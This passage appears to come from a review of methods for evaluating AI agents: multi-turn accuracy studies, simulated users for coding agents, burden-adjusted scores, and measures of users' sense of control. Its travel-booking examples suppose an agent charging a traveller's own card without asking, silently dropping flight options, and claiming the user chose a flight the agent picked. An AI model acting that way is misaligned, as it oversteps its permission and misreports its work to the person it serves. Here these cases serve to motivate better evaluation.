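Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the original tasks and tested eight models, whose average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy barely changed on code (96% to 93%) but fell from 95% to 77% on maths and from 94% to 43% on database queries.

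The database result needs some caution because something in the test may be capping the score. Five of the eight models, from an open model with 26 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 5, scored either 42% or 43%, and such different models are unlikely to fail at the same rate by coincidence. One possible cause is the rule that only the final reply counts, under which a model would fail if it gave the right query a turn earlier and did not repeat it.

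Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user suggest a change and then reject it, for example by considering two bags of something instead of four before staying with four. This lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 percentage points, although the task was unchanged. Of the new errors, 59.6% contained the rejected value.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested different kinds of change to a user's request, separately and together. They kept the original request as the last turn, so that its existing answer still applied, and invented earlier turns that led up to it. On maths problems, GPT-5.5 scored 99% with the whole request, 96% when the user held back two details, 97% when the user revised two, and 87.5% when the user twice switched to a related task. With all three kinds of change it scored 80.5%. On real programming problems its score fell only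 from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks out of 50. A strong model can apparently handle a couple of late details, but is less reliable when it has to determine which parts of an earlier task still apply.

Training can also reduce the weakness. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to answer a request given gradually as they would answer the complete one, which brought them to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance. This fits the argument of Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models can do these tasks but misread what the user wants.

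Laban and colleagues present their simulator as a way to study models, not users. They suspect that real conversations go worse because people also wander off the subject. But real people might do better in one respect, because they can point out a wrong answer or start again with a fuller request, while the simulated user only supplies the next piece of its request.

### Replaying a real session

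Programming tests have moved towards simulated users who act more independently. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) simulates a terse senior developer who reveals requirements one at a time. *SWE-Together* (2026) starts from real sessions and gives the simulator a script of the user's own messages, with a condition for sending each one. These messages are authentic, but the simulator has none to send when a new agent does something the script does not cover.

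*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replaces the script with an intent model, which records what the user wanted and why they spoke up when they did. Language models draft the intent model from the recording, then review and revise it. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it and may have conditions for raising or dropping it. In one session, a programmer wanted a command to print its help text if someone typed it without saying what to explain.

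| Intent | Criteria | When the user raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Print the help text | It appears when the option is missing, and the command otherwise works as before | In the opening request |
| Use a new branch (a separate line of changes) | The branch holds all the changes | At any time |
| Review the changes | The agent approves them or asks for corrections | Once the help text works |
| Add a hint saying why the help appears | The hint comes before the help text and is a small change | If a review suggests it |

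An intent is *blocked* until its conditions hold. It is then *open*, meaning the simulated user may mention it, and becomes *raised* once the user does. It becomes *satisfied* when the agent's work meets every criterion. A raised intent can also be *dropped* if new information makes it pointless, or *abandoned* if the agent makes no progress on it for four turns.

After each agent turn, the simulator goes through three steps. In this session, a new agent made the command print its help text even when the option was present.

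1. **Assess.** A language model compares the agent's work with the criteria and conditions. It found that the help text appeared when it should, but that the command no longer worked as before in other cases.
2. **Update.** Fixed rules change the states. The first intent stayed raised with one of two criteria met, so the review stayed blocked.
3. **Respond.** A language model chooses what to mention and writes a message in the user's style. The simulated user asked the agent to limit the change to cases where the option was missing.

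The agent fixed this, and the simulated user asked for a review using the project's own review command. The agent could not run the command, a problem that had not occurred in the recording, so the simulated user asked it to review the changes directly. The review did not suggest a hint, and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay, the review suggested a hint, and the simulated user then asked for it.

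In the same example, the real programmer had stopped the recorded agent as it began to edit and told it to create a branch first. The simulated user let the new agent edit for three turns without mentioning a branch. The simulation preserved the preference for a branch but not its urgency, which matters if one wants to measure control over how an agent works.

### Does the simulated user behave like the real one?

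Kim and colleagues tested the simulator on 89 recorded sessions, 65 from SWE-Together and 24 from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions with coding agents. They compared it with the two earlier simulators and with a plain simulator that received the same intents and an instruction to reply as the user.

In the replication test, each simulator wrote the user's next message at every point in a recorded session, and a model judge rated how similar it was to the real one. SWE-WhatIf scored 53.2 out of 100, slightly ahead of SWE-Together at 51.3 and well ahead of SWE-Interact at 35.0. SWE-WhatIf's score is only about 3.1 on the judge's original scale of 1 to 5. The robustness test repeated this on sessions that a model had paraphrased, and SWE-WhatIf and SWE-Together scored almost the same (45.1 and 44.7).

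Neither test shows how the simulator handles a new situation. For the adaptation test, the researchers found the actions that drew pushback from the real user, then instructed one agent to repeat them and another to avoid them. If the simulator is faithful, the agent that avoids them should do better. With SWE-WhatIf as the simulator, that agent won 66.3% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. With the other simulators, it won 50.6% to 55.6% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Even with SWE-WhatIf, the agent that repeated the actions won in 23 of the 89 sessions.

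The simulators failed in different ways. The table gives the share of replays with at least one error of each kind.

| Simulator | Asked too early | Asked for extra work | Let the agent carry on when the user had stepped in | Left out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
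| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

A simulated user hides the difference between an agent that needs steering and one that doesn't if it states all its requests at the start, or if it waits to be prompted and then accepts everything. SWE-WhatIf avoids most of this passivity, but in about half of its replays the simulated user asked for work that the real user never wanted, such as another round of checks. A language model made these judgments, and it agreed reasonably well with one of the researchers on a sample (a kappa of 0.65).

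How human a simulator seems depends heavily on who is judging. Human annotators could not reliably tell *SWE-Together*'s simulated sessions from real ones. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna a similar task, it separated that simulator's sessions from real ones almost perfectly, but did much less well with those of SWE-WhatIf. Keeping to a goal also doesn't make a simulator lifelike. Raters for *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) gave its simulator full marks in 97.5% of dialogues for keeping to its assigned goal and environment, which is easier than reacting as a particular person would.

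### Scoring success and effort together

Two agents can reach the same result with very different amounts of help. Kim and colleagues therefore adjust the share of goals met, *s*, by the number of messages the user had to send:

burden-adjusted success = *s* × (*r* + 1) / (*m* + 1),

where *r* is the number of follow-up messages in the real session and *m* the number in the replay. If an agent meets 80% of the goals, and the replay took 7 follow-up messages where the real session took 4, the score is 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. With 4 messages it would have been 0.8.

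The formula fixes how results trade off against effort. In a session with 4 real follow-ups, an agent that meets every goal in 4 messages scores 1 × 5/5 = 1. An agent that meets only 60% of them in 2 messages scores 0.6 × 5/3, which is also 1. Not every user would accept that tradeoff. Scores can also exceed 1, so they are not percentages of work done.

### Which agent suits which user

The researchers used the score to rank five models on 58 of the sessions. They then divided the sessions by how the user had steered: by whether the user had requests that depended on events, such as the hint that only a review could prompt, and separately by whether the opening request was detailed or brief. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100.

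| Model | All 58 sessions | No event-dependent requests (35) | Event-dependent requests (23) | Detailed opening (26) | Brief opening (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.6 | 79.4 | 85.0 | 70.5 | 90.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0 | 70.6 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.2 | 86.3 | 63.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.7 | 76.9 | 63.7 | 74.5 | 69.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 67.7 |

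GPT-6 Sol was the best choice for users who stated their requirements at the start, while the Claude models did better when requirements emerged during the session. Users in the first group would have chosen the wrong model if they had relied on an overall ranking. Each model replayed each session only once and the groups are small, so the order within a group could easily change on a second run.

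Kim and colleagues' overall ranking agreed better with Agent Arena, which is based on real users' sessions, than the published SWE-Together ranking did. They suggest that their ranking may therefore be closer to how real users judge agents. But the comparison covers only five models, and their ranking orders one pair differently from Agent Arena, compared with two pairs for the SWE-Together ranking.

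Asking the person whose session it was is a more direct test of fit. Sixteen users of coding agents each supplied one of their sessions and predicted how three named agents would handle it. They then read replays without knowing which agent was which. Fourteen ranked the agents differently afterwards, and ten changed their first choice. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session. Participants marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them, and 13% as not like them.

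The comparison is promising because it uses the person's own work and lets them apply their own standards. One participant preferred an agent that "listened to what I had to say" to one that kept proposing its own ideas, a preference no list of goals would have contained. But participants read at most three turns per agent, and the agents worked in partly rebuilt projects without network access. The study shows that replays change people's choices. Testing whether the new choices are better would require letting people work with both their first and second choices and seeing which they keep.

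One session also gives little evidence about a person. The intent model treats anything the user did not object to as accepted, and the simulator leaves out anything the recording gives no evidence about. If the traveller's earlier agent never used a personal card, a simulated traveller built from that session would have no reason to object when a new agent uses one. Several sessions per person would help, especially ones in which something went wrong.

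### Is another message a cost?

Burden-adjusted success penalizes every follow-up. Few people like repeating instructions to an agent, and *SWE-Together* provides some support for the penalty. It found that agents with better results drew fewer corrections from the simulated user.

Other messages let a user stay in charge. Suppose the booking agent finds that the company account has expired and asks whether to use the traveller's own card. If the real session had 4 follow-ups and the question adds a fifth, a perfect score falls from 1 to 5/6, or about 0.83. An agent that charges the card without asking keeps the full score, unless the listed goals include getting permission. The traveller who considers the longer trip to JFK and names a price for it also sends an extra message, and benefits from doing so.

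The choice affects the published rankings. In sessions without event-dependent requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 71.6% of the goals and GPT-6 Luna met 67.5%, yet Luna ranked higher because its users sent fewer messages, an average of 5.7 compared with 6.7. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both met 71.9% of the goals, with averages of 5.5 and 5.6 messages, but their scores differ by 7 points. The score multiplies success by a ratio in each session before averaging, so a few unusually short replays can change a model's score substantially.

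Kim and colleagues acknowledge that counting messages only approximates the effort of writing and reading. A reply of "Yes" counts as much as a page of corrections, and silently checking the work isn't counted at all. An evaluator who cares about control should report goals met and messages separately, and sort the messages by what prompted them. Messages that correct the agent's mistakes can count against it, but messages conveying decisions the user wanted to make should not. If the user never got to make one of those decisions, that may be a more serious finding than a correction. Users differ in which decisions they want to make, so the evaluator has to learn this from each user instead of using a formula.

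### Simulated users compared with real people

These tests depend on how closely simulated users behave like people. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play airline and shop customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test. The agent that served them also handled the same tasks with 31 simulated users.

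The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers made the tasks easier because they volunteered details such as order numbers and seldom lost patience. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the human messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. When the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the participants, it matched some of their habits better but resembled them less overall.

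Simulated users also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 gave it higher ratings for human-likeness and for willingness to use it again. The test's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, could not replace people's ratings either. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. People may be wrong in these cases, since a customer sees the conversation but not the database, and may never notice a wrong charge.

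The participants were also playing a role, following written instructions about a stranger's order, so they had less at stake than a real customer. Their behaviour also may not carry over to programming. The study is strong evidence that simulators differ from people in the same role, but weaker evidence about how either would compare with someone whose own money is involved.

Uneven accuracy in simulated users is worse than a general bias when measuring fit to individuals. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that simulated the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, and they were least accurate at simulating speakers of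 Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A developer who chose an agent by simulation could serve those speakers worse without seeing it in the scores.

A simulator could also favour one of the agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made simulated users give more favourable feedback to a selected agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but four existing methods for checking simulators all failed to detect it. The SWE-WhatIf rankings could be biased in the same way, because OpenAI models played the user and judged success, and two of the five competing agents ran on OpenAI models. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but it would be sensible to repeat the replays with a simulator and judge from other developers.

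Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to check whether the ranking holds. A claim about one user would require that user to be among the people repeating the tasks.

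## Measuring whether users feel in control

Researchers can simulate a user's messages, but they have to study real people to learn whether users feel in control. Psychologists call this experience the sense of agency, and Didion and colleagues explain that it has two levels. The feeling of agency is the background experience of doing something, such as pressing a switch and seeing the light come on. People notice it most when it fails, as when the light stays off. The judgement of agency is a conclusion people reach afterwards about who or what caused the result. Researchers measure the judgement by asking for a rating. They measure the feeling through how people perceive time, because a question would make people stop and reflect.

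### A feeling measured in milliseconds

When people act deliberately, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Psychologists call this intentional binding. If the movement is involuntary, for instance because a mechanical arm moves the person's finger, the interval tends to seem longer than it was.

*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) brought two ways of measuring this effect into HCI. In the first, people watch a small clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds, and report where it pointed when they pressed a button or heard the resulting beep. Trials with only the press or only the beep give a baseline for how accurately they read the clock. This method is fairly robust, but people can't look at anything else while they do it.

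The second method, interval estimation, only requires people to guess how long the effect took to follow the action. The score is

error = estimated interval − actual interval.

Suppose a beep comes 400 milliseconds after a press. Someone who guesses 350 has an error of −50. If the same person guesses 430 in another condition, the error is +30. Researchers take the first condition to have the stronger feeling of agency because its error is 80 milliseconds lower. Single guesses vary a lot, so researchers average over dozens of trials. People also misjudge intervals for reasons unrelated to agency, so Coyle and colleagues recommend using the method to compare conditions, not to measure binding within a single condition.

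Researchers used people's estimates of a short delay to study what happens when a computer helps them. Participants chose one of two targets on a screen and moved the mouse pointer to it as fast as they could. Hitting the target caused a beep, and participants estimated the delay between the hit and the beep. An algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearest target, and the researchers varied the strength of the pull. The analysis covers 24 people, who each completed 36 trials at every level of help.

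| Help from the computer | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

Among neighbouring levels, only mild and medium differed significantly. Coyle and colleagues suggest there may be a tipping point, below which a computer can help without weakening the feeling of agency. The averages fit that idea, but individual scores varied widely (standard deviations of 71 to 86 milliseconds) and the overall test only just reached significance, so the tipping point needs confirming.

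The researchers designed the task so that the computer would hardly ever pull the pointer towards the wrong target, which means people felt less agency even over a result they had intended. At the high level, the pointer also kept moving to the target if the person stopped moving the mouse. This removed some of the control people had at the medium level, but the measure detected no further loss of agency.

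### Telling a computer what to do

With an agent, the user may contribute only a single instruction. Didion and colleagues studied a very simple case, in which a person presses a key, a computer announces a direction in a synthetic voice, and an object on the screen moves that way. They adapted an earlier experiment on pairs of people, in which a leader's keypress prompted a follower to press a second key. In that earlier experiment, leaders showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the effect of that action.

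The first of Didion's two experiments ran online, with 35 people in the analysis. In each round, the participant pressed a key, then heard a beep, then heard the computer's voice, and then saw a square move, with gaps of 200 to 700 milliseconds between events. In half of the 120 rounds, the participant pressed an arrow key and the computer announced that direction. In the other half, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. After each round, participants estimated one of the three gaps.

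Participants experienced the gap between their keypress and the beep as shorter than it was, and the gap between the voice and the movement as longer. Their estimates of the middle gap, between the beep and the voice, showed no significant bias. Choosing the direction made no detectable difference to any of these results.

Participants had little reason to care where the square went, so the second experiment (47 people in the analysis) replaced it with a game character that won or lost 10 points depending on which way it moved. The researchers also removed the beep, so that the voice responded directly to the keypress. The average error was −41.9 milliseconds for the gap between the keypress and the voice. For the gap between the voice and the movement, it was +30.6 milliseconds, not significantly different from zero. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's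 action but not over the final outcome. Only the second experiment supports the claim about the computer's action, because the first experiment found no binding between the beep and the voice.

In the second experiment, participants also rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the character's movement in the last round. They mostly saw themselves as the cause when they had chosen the direction. When the computer had chosen it, they mostly did not, whether the character won or lost points.

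According to Didion and colleagues, people judge that they caused an outcome when the outcome is meaningful and their command is specific. The ratings support the claim about specific commands but don't test the claim about meaning, because they were collected only in the second experiment, where every round had points at stake.

Participants may still have felt some agency over the outcome. They estimated the gap between the voice and the movement, both of which the computer produced. They did not estimate the whole time from the keypress to the movement, where one would expect binding if they felt that their keypress had moved the character. The researchers also used a regression to correct the errors for the length of the gap. Errors corrected this way average zero over all the trials in the regression, so if they are negative for one gap, they will tend to be positive for another. Didion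 and colleagues report that the uncorrected errors followed a similar pattern, but it is safer to conclude that binding was weaker for the later gap than that there was none.

People determined the direction with the arrow keys but not with the space bar. Only their ratings, not their time estimates, reflected this difference, which may be the more useful result for anyone measuring control.

Didion and colleagues recommend that designers use "friction" to make people reflect when they should take responsibility for an instruction. They did not test friction, but their results suggest that the kind of friction would matter. An agent that stops to ask which account to charge gives the traveller a specific choice, like the arrow keys. Asking "Are you sure?" also slows the traveller down, but it leaves the choice of account with the agent.

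### When the measures disagree

If binding and ratings measured the same thing, people who showed stronger binding should also give higher ratings. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies that found no such correlation, and others in which people showed binding for actions they had only watched.

Coyle and colleagues had found much stronger binding when people caused a beep by tapping their own forearm (109 milliseconds) than by pressing a button (43 milliseconds), although the delay before the beep was the same. Bergström and colleagues started from this odd result and found the same pattern, with 96 milliseconds for the arm, 54 for the button and 41 for a laptop's touchpad. They then had 42 people play a three-minute shooting game with each input method and rate how much control they felt.

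Players rated their control higher with the arm than with the touchpad, as expected from the binding results, but no higher than with the button. They also hit slightly more targets with the button (95.9%) than with the arm (92.2%). Bergström and colleagues suggest that other parts of the experience, such as doing well, affect ratings of control.

In studies of generative systems, people who get better pictures from a newer model may report more control over it, even if they have the same prompt box as before. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking about control before the result appears, or by comparing interfaces whose results are equally good.

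Switching to time estimates would not help much. In these experiments the effect followed the action in less than a second, while an image generator may take several seconds and an agent can work for an hour. The clock method also takes more than 20 minutes for each condition, and interval estimation needs dozens of repetitions of the same small action, which doesn't suit tasks like booking a flight. For most generative systems, researchers will have to rely on ratings and be careful about what influences them.

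### Feeling in control of a robot

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used ratings to compare ways of sharing work between a person and a household robot. The 21 participants read descriptions of four robots and imagined using them. For each robot, they answered six questions on a 1-to-5 scale about control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility. The researchers adapted the questions from an existing scale.

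The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings. Its coefficients imply the following differences from a robot the user operates by remote control.

| Robot | Difference in felt agency |
|---|---|
| Learns from the user's demonstrations, then acts alone | −0.87 |
| Acts alone as its manufacturer programmed it | −1.88 |
| A hired professional operates it remotely | −2.00 |

By these estimates, users' sense of control depends less on a robot's autonomy than on who decides what it does. People expected to feel about as little control over a robot operated by another person as over a fully autonomous one, but much more over a robot they had taught themselves. Teaching a robot what to do before it acts resembles a specification design, so the result suggests that users can delegate the work and still feel that they make the decisions. Participants cared more about keeping control when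 the stakes were higher, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

The descriptions differed in other ways, though. Participants read that the robot they would teach would follow their preferences and that they could take over with a controller at any time, while the fully autonomous one might start tasks nobody had asked for. So it is unclear how much of the difference in ratings comes from the teaching. Participants also rated robots they had never used, and someone whose robot had learned the wrong lesson from a demonstration might feel differently. All 21 participants were aged 18 to 34, and 18 of them were women.

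### Questionnaires about fit to intention

Users can feel in control of a result that isn't what they wanted. Two 2026 papers, *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* and *ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues), note that no standard measure exists of how well an AI system's output fits a user's intentions, and both build a questionnaire from the three gaps of envisioning. *ToMigo* evaluates a system that shows users an editable map of how it interprets their design.

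Each questionnaire has one favourable and one unfavourable statement for every gap, plus a pair about envisioning in general. The table paraphrases the version for image generation.

| Part | Favourable statement | Unfavourable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | The system helped me work out how to get the best image for my purpose | The system drew me away from my aim, and the image missed it |
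| Instruction gap | The system helped me find the right input | The way the system read my input disappointed me |
| Intentionality gap | The system helped me get clear about what I wanted | I could not tell whether, or how, the system might get closer to my intention |
| Envisioning overall | The system led me to consider more kinds of image that would suit my goal | The system made better alternatives harder to picture |

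Participants rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. For each part, the researchers reverse the rating of the unfavourable statement by subtracting it from 8, then average the result with the rating of the favourable one. Someone who gives 6 to the favourable statement and 3 to the unfavourable one scores (6 + 5) / 2 = 5.5 for that part. The scores for the four parts add up to a total between 4 and 28.

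*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation* reports an average total of 21.84 for its system and 18.23 for ordinary prompting, which it describes as a 19.8% improvement. That percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the answers ran from 0 to 6, the same ratings would give a 25% improvement. Reporting a difference of 3.6 points on a scale with a range of 24 is clearer.

Both papers justify their items by referring to the theory. Neither reports checking whether people answer the paired statements consistently, whether they would give similar answers a day later, or whether high scores go with other evidence of a good fit. Yang and colleagues did check the consistency of answers to their six questions about robots (Cronbach's alpha was 0.847, where 1 means perfectly consistent answers). This check requires no extra data. The two questionnaires also don't corroborate each other much, since the papers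 share two authors. Subramonyam, who helped develop the theory, is also an author of *ToMigo*, which gives some assurance that its items reflect the theory but doesn't show that they measure fit.

The wording of the questionnaires suggests that they mostly measure support for envisioning. They are reasonable measures of that, but calling the total "alignment" is misleading. Only the unfavourable statement about capability directly concerns whether the image matched the user's aim, and it combines this with a complaint that the system led the user astray. Most of the other statements concern the help the system gave along the way. A user who knew exactly what they wanted, typed it and got it would have little reason to agree that the system had clarified their intention or widened their ideas, so a perfect result could get a mediocre score. A system that steered the user towards a different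 picture could score well on both of those statements.

In a separate study, Hegemann and colleagues used a more direct method. People described a design they wanted and then listed at least four features it should have. The system received only the description. People then rated the resulting design from 1 to 5 on how well it represented each feature and how well it matched their idea overall. Ratings of single features varied more than overall ratings, so an evaluator who saw only the overall rating could miss a feature that the system got badly wrong.

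This method closely matches the definition of intent as a set of conditions on the result, and it lets each user supply their own. It also shows which conditions the system could have known about. About half of the features were explicit in the description and another 35% followed from it, but 16% had little connection with it or contradicted it. When a design lacks a feature from this last group, the system may have done what the user said and still needed to ask. The method can't capture conditions that people discover only when they see the result.

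### What workload, ownership and satisfaction add

A system can also do what the user intended but take too much effort to use. The usual measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate the mental demand, physical demand and time pressure of a task, how hard they worked, how frustrated they were and how well they performed. The performance rating measures success rather than effort, so averaging all six ratings makes a demanding task look less demanding if it went well. Reporting the ratings separately avoids this problem.

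*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation* found no significant difference on any of the six workload measures between answering the system's questions and writing prompts. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that there is no difference. Hegemann and colleagues handled a similar question better. To show that their system's designs fitted users' ideas as well as an ordinary generator's did, they tested whether the difference was within 0.15 points, and found that it was. A claim that a system adds no workload needs the same kind of test.

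Low workload can also be a warning sign, because an agent that makes decisions the user wanted to make leaves the user with less to do.

Scales of ownership measure whether something feels like one's own. Bergström and colleagues asked people whether the device felt like part of their body. That question came from research on virtual hands and makes no sense for a letter or a travel plan. Studies of generated work need items about the work itself, such as whether the user would put their name to it. Ownership can differ from control. A manager may control every word of a speech through repeated corrections and still regard it as the speechwriter's. People may also feel that an opinion piece is theirs after a biased assistant has shifted their opinion, as happened in the co-writing experiments. The best reason to measure ownership is that it may predict what people do next, as it did for goals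 that people wrote themselves or received from a language model.

General measures of satisfaction are the least specific. In UMUX-LITE, a short questionnaire, users rate only two statements, that the system's capabilities meet their requirements and that it is easy to use. Other measures separate usefulness from appeal, which can matter. In the shooting game, people found the button more practical than tapping their arm, but less captivating and creative. A single satisfaction score would have combined these opinions. A user may also be satisfied because a system is fast or pleasant, or because they never noticed its mistakes.

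### Control that users feel and control that they have

Suppose an agent discards every flight from JFK without telling the traveller, then shows them three other flights and asks them to pick one. The traveller reasonably feels that the decision was theirs, but they had no say over the airport. A high rating of control would accurately reflect their choice among the three flights but overstate their control over the airport.

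Ratings can also depend on what people are told about their own role. Limerick, in *The experience of agency in HCI*, cites an experiment in which changing how much control people thought they had over an action altered their sense of agency. Didion and colleagues describe another in which people working with a computer showed no sign of the shared feeling of agency found in pairs of people, but still judged that they had caused an outcome when told they had. An agent that reports "I've booked the flight you chose" might raise the traveller's rating in the same way, even if the agent chose the flight.

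Conversely, users can feel less in control than they are. If an agent books exactly the right flight without asking anything, the traveller may feel that they had little to do with it, much like the people whose pointer drifted to the correct target. But if the agent listed every step and the traveller could have cancelled at any point, they had plenty of control and didn't need to use it. A low rating of control would then not be evidence that the agent failed to carry out their intent, though it might explain why they were reluctant to take responsibility for the booking.

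An evaluator can't distinguish these cases by asking a single question about control. They could instead list the decisions behind a result, such as which airport, fare and payment account to use. For each decision, the evaluator would check whether the user could have made, inspected, changed or stopped it, and then ask the user the same question. Testing the system is better than relying on its description, because a setting may have no effect.

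The number of decisions on which the user's answer and the test disagree shows how much the user overestimates or underestimates their control. A traveller who wrongly believes they can't change the airport needs a clearer interface, while one who wrongly believes they approved the payment needs to know about the charge in time to dispute it.

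## Experiments on helping users specify what they want

In a specification design, the user makes decisions before the system produces anything. Few people can list all the decisions that will matter, so researchers have built systems that elicit a specification from the user and then let the user check it. The four main methods require different kinds of knowledge.

| Method | What the user does | What the user must already know |
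|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Answers in words | What they want, clearly enough to describe it |
| Choosing among examples | Picks the closest option | Enough to recognise a better option on seeing it |
| Editable description | Corrects the system's interpretation | What each part of the description means for the result |
| Approving tests | Says whether an input should give a certain output | The right answer in particular cases |

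### Questions in words

Someone who enjoys articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or may want to improve their own serve. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 resolve such ambiguities by asking. They call the approach generative active task elicitation (GATE), because the model writes its own questions instead of choosing examples from a fixed collection. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

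total = *α* × *C* + *β* × *D*,

where *C* is the user's time and effort, *D* is how far the system's choices differ from the user's own, and *α* and *β* set how much each counts. A long interview could bring *D* close to zero and still be a poor design. In their experiments, Li and colleagues fixed the time at five minutes and compared how well the methods fitted the user.

GPT-4 generated three kinds of question for users. Open questions, such as what hobbies a person enjoys and why, can elicit the widest range of information but suit people who can describe their own tastes. Yes-or-no questions are easier to answer. The third kind presents an invented example, such as an article on fusion cooking, and the user only has to give an opinion of it.

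The 388 participants conveyed their preferences about article recommendations, the ethics of stealing a loaf of bread, or the email addresses a program should accept. They did this by answering GPT-4's questions, writing prompts or labelling examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases, and its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person answered no, it scored 0.2. The questions often yielded more useful information than the prompts or labelled examples. People also found answering them less effort, and said they raised considerations they had not anticipated.

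Predicting new decisions is a stronger test than asking users whether they feel understood. But participants made those decisions after the interview, so GPT-4's questions may have helped form the views it was then tested on predicting.

Li and colleagues only prompted GPT-4 to ask questions, but later researchers trained models to do it. STaR-GATE trains a model on its own questions that led to better answers, and CollabLLM trains a model based on how each reply affects the rest of a simulated conversation. Neither method reliably teaches a model when to ask. In the small trial by Jo and colleagues, STaR-GATE tended to ask too often and CollabLLM tended to answer too soon.

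### Questions in pictures

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* describes a system, APE, for people who would recognize the right picture if they saw it. In the paper's example, a hiker types "an app icon for hiking". APE asks what the main element should be and shows pictures with a mountain, a backpack, boots or a trail. The hiker picks the mountain, and APE adds it to a list of requirements that the hiker can edit.

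To decide what to ask next, a language model suggests features that the user has not yet specified and imagines several complete designs that fit the answers so far. The spread of those designs shows how uncertain the model is about each feature. APE gives each possible question the score

score = *w* × *H*, with *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *w* is how much the feature affects the fit, *p* is the probability of each answer, and *H* is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Suppose the four main elements are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, *H* is 2 bits. If the model is 90% sure that the background should be green and gives blue the other 10%, *H* is only 0.47 bits. With weights of 0.8 for the main element and 0.5 for the background, the scores are 1.6 and 0.23, so APE asks about the main element.

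This rule reduces the number of questions when the user has ordinary tastes. But someone who wants a purple background may never get a question about it, because the model assigns that preference a very low probability. They can still add the requirement to the list, but only if they think of it.

To make the options comparable, APE generates their pictures from the same random seed and changes only the feature being compared. Once the user is satisfied with the list of requirements, a language model writes guidelines for prompting the specific image generator, then uses them to turn the whole list into one prompt.

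The researchers first tested APE with simulated users on 29 professional design tasks. An automatic measure of similarity to reference pictures gave these averages:

| How the system obtained the prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Original short prompt | 0.471 |
| Automatic rewriting without questions | 0.513 |
| Questions chosen by a language model without the scoring rule | 0.596 |
| APE | 0.613 |

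Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. The scoring rule added only 0.017, much less than the uncertainty in either average, and on business cards the simpler questioner did better. On a second set of 30 everyday tasks, no method changed the similarity much.

In the main study, 128 people each had up to 15 minutes to create a design of their own, half with APE and half by writing prompts. APE scored about 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than prompting on each of the envisioning questionnaire's four parts, which used a 7-point scale. People who used image generators at least weekly rated ordinary prompting higher than less experienced people did (19.7 versus 17.6 out of 28), while both groups rated APE at about 21.8. APE's questions may therefore help less experienced people most, but the study was too small to establish this.

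APE users generated an average of 4.88 pictures before they were satisfied, compared with 8.06 for people writing prompts. The paper describes this as a 39.5% reduction in "iteration cost", but that figure leaves out the questions APE asked. Its 64 users answered 676 questions, or nearly 11 each, usually by comparing several pictures. They rated only 53% of the questions as useful, and some wanted to skip questions or go back. The evidence doesn't show that APE saves effort overall, particularly as the researchers compared the number of pictures and not the time people took. Choosing a picture may well be easier than rewriting a prompt, though, and the researchers detected no difference in workload.

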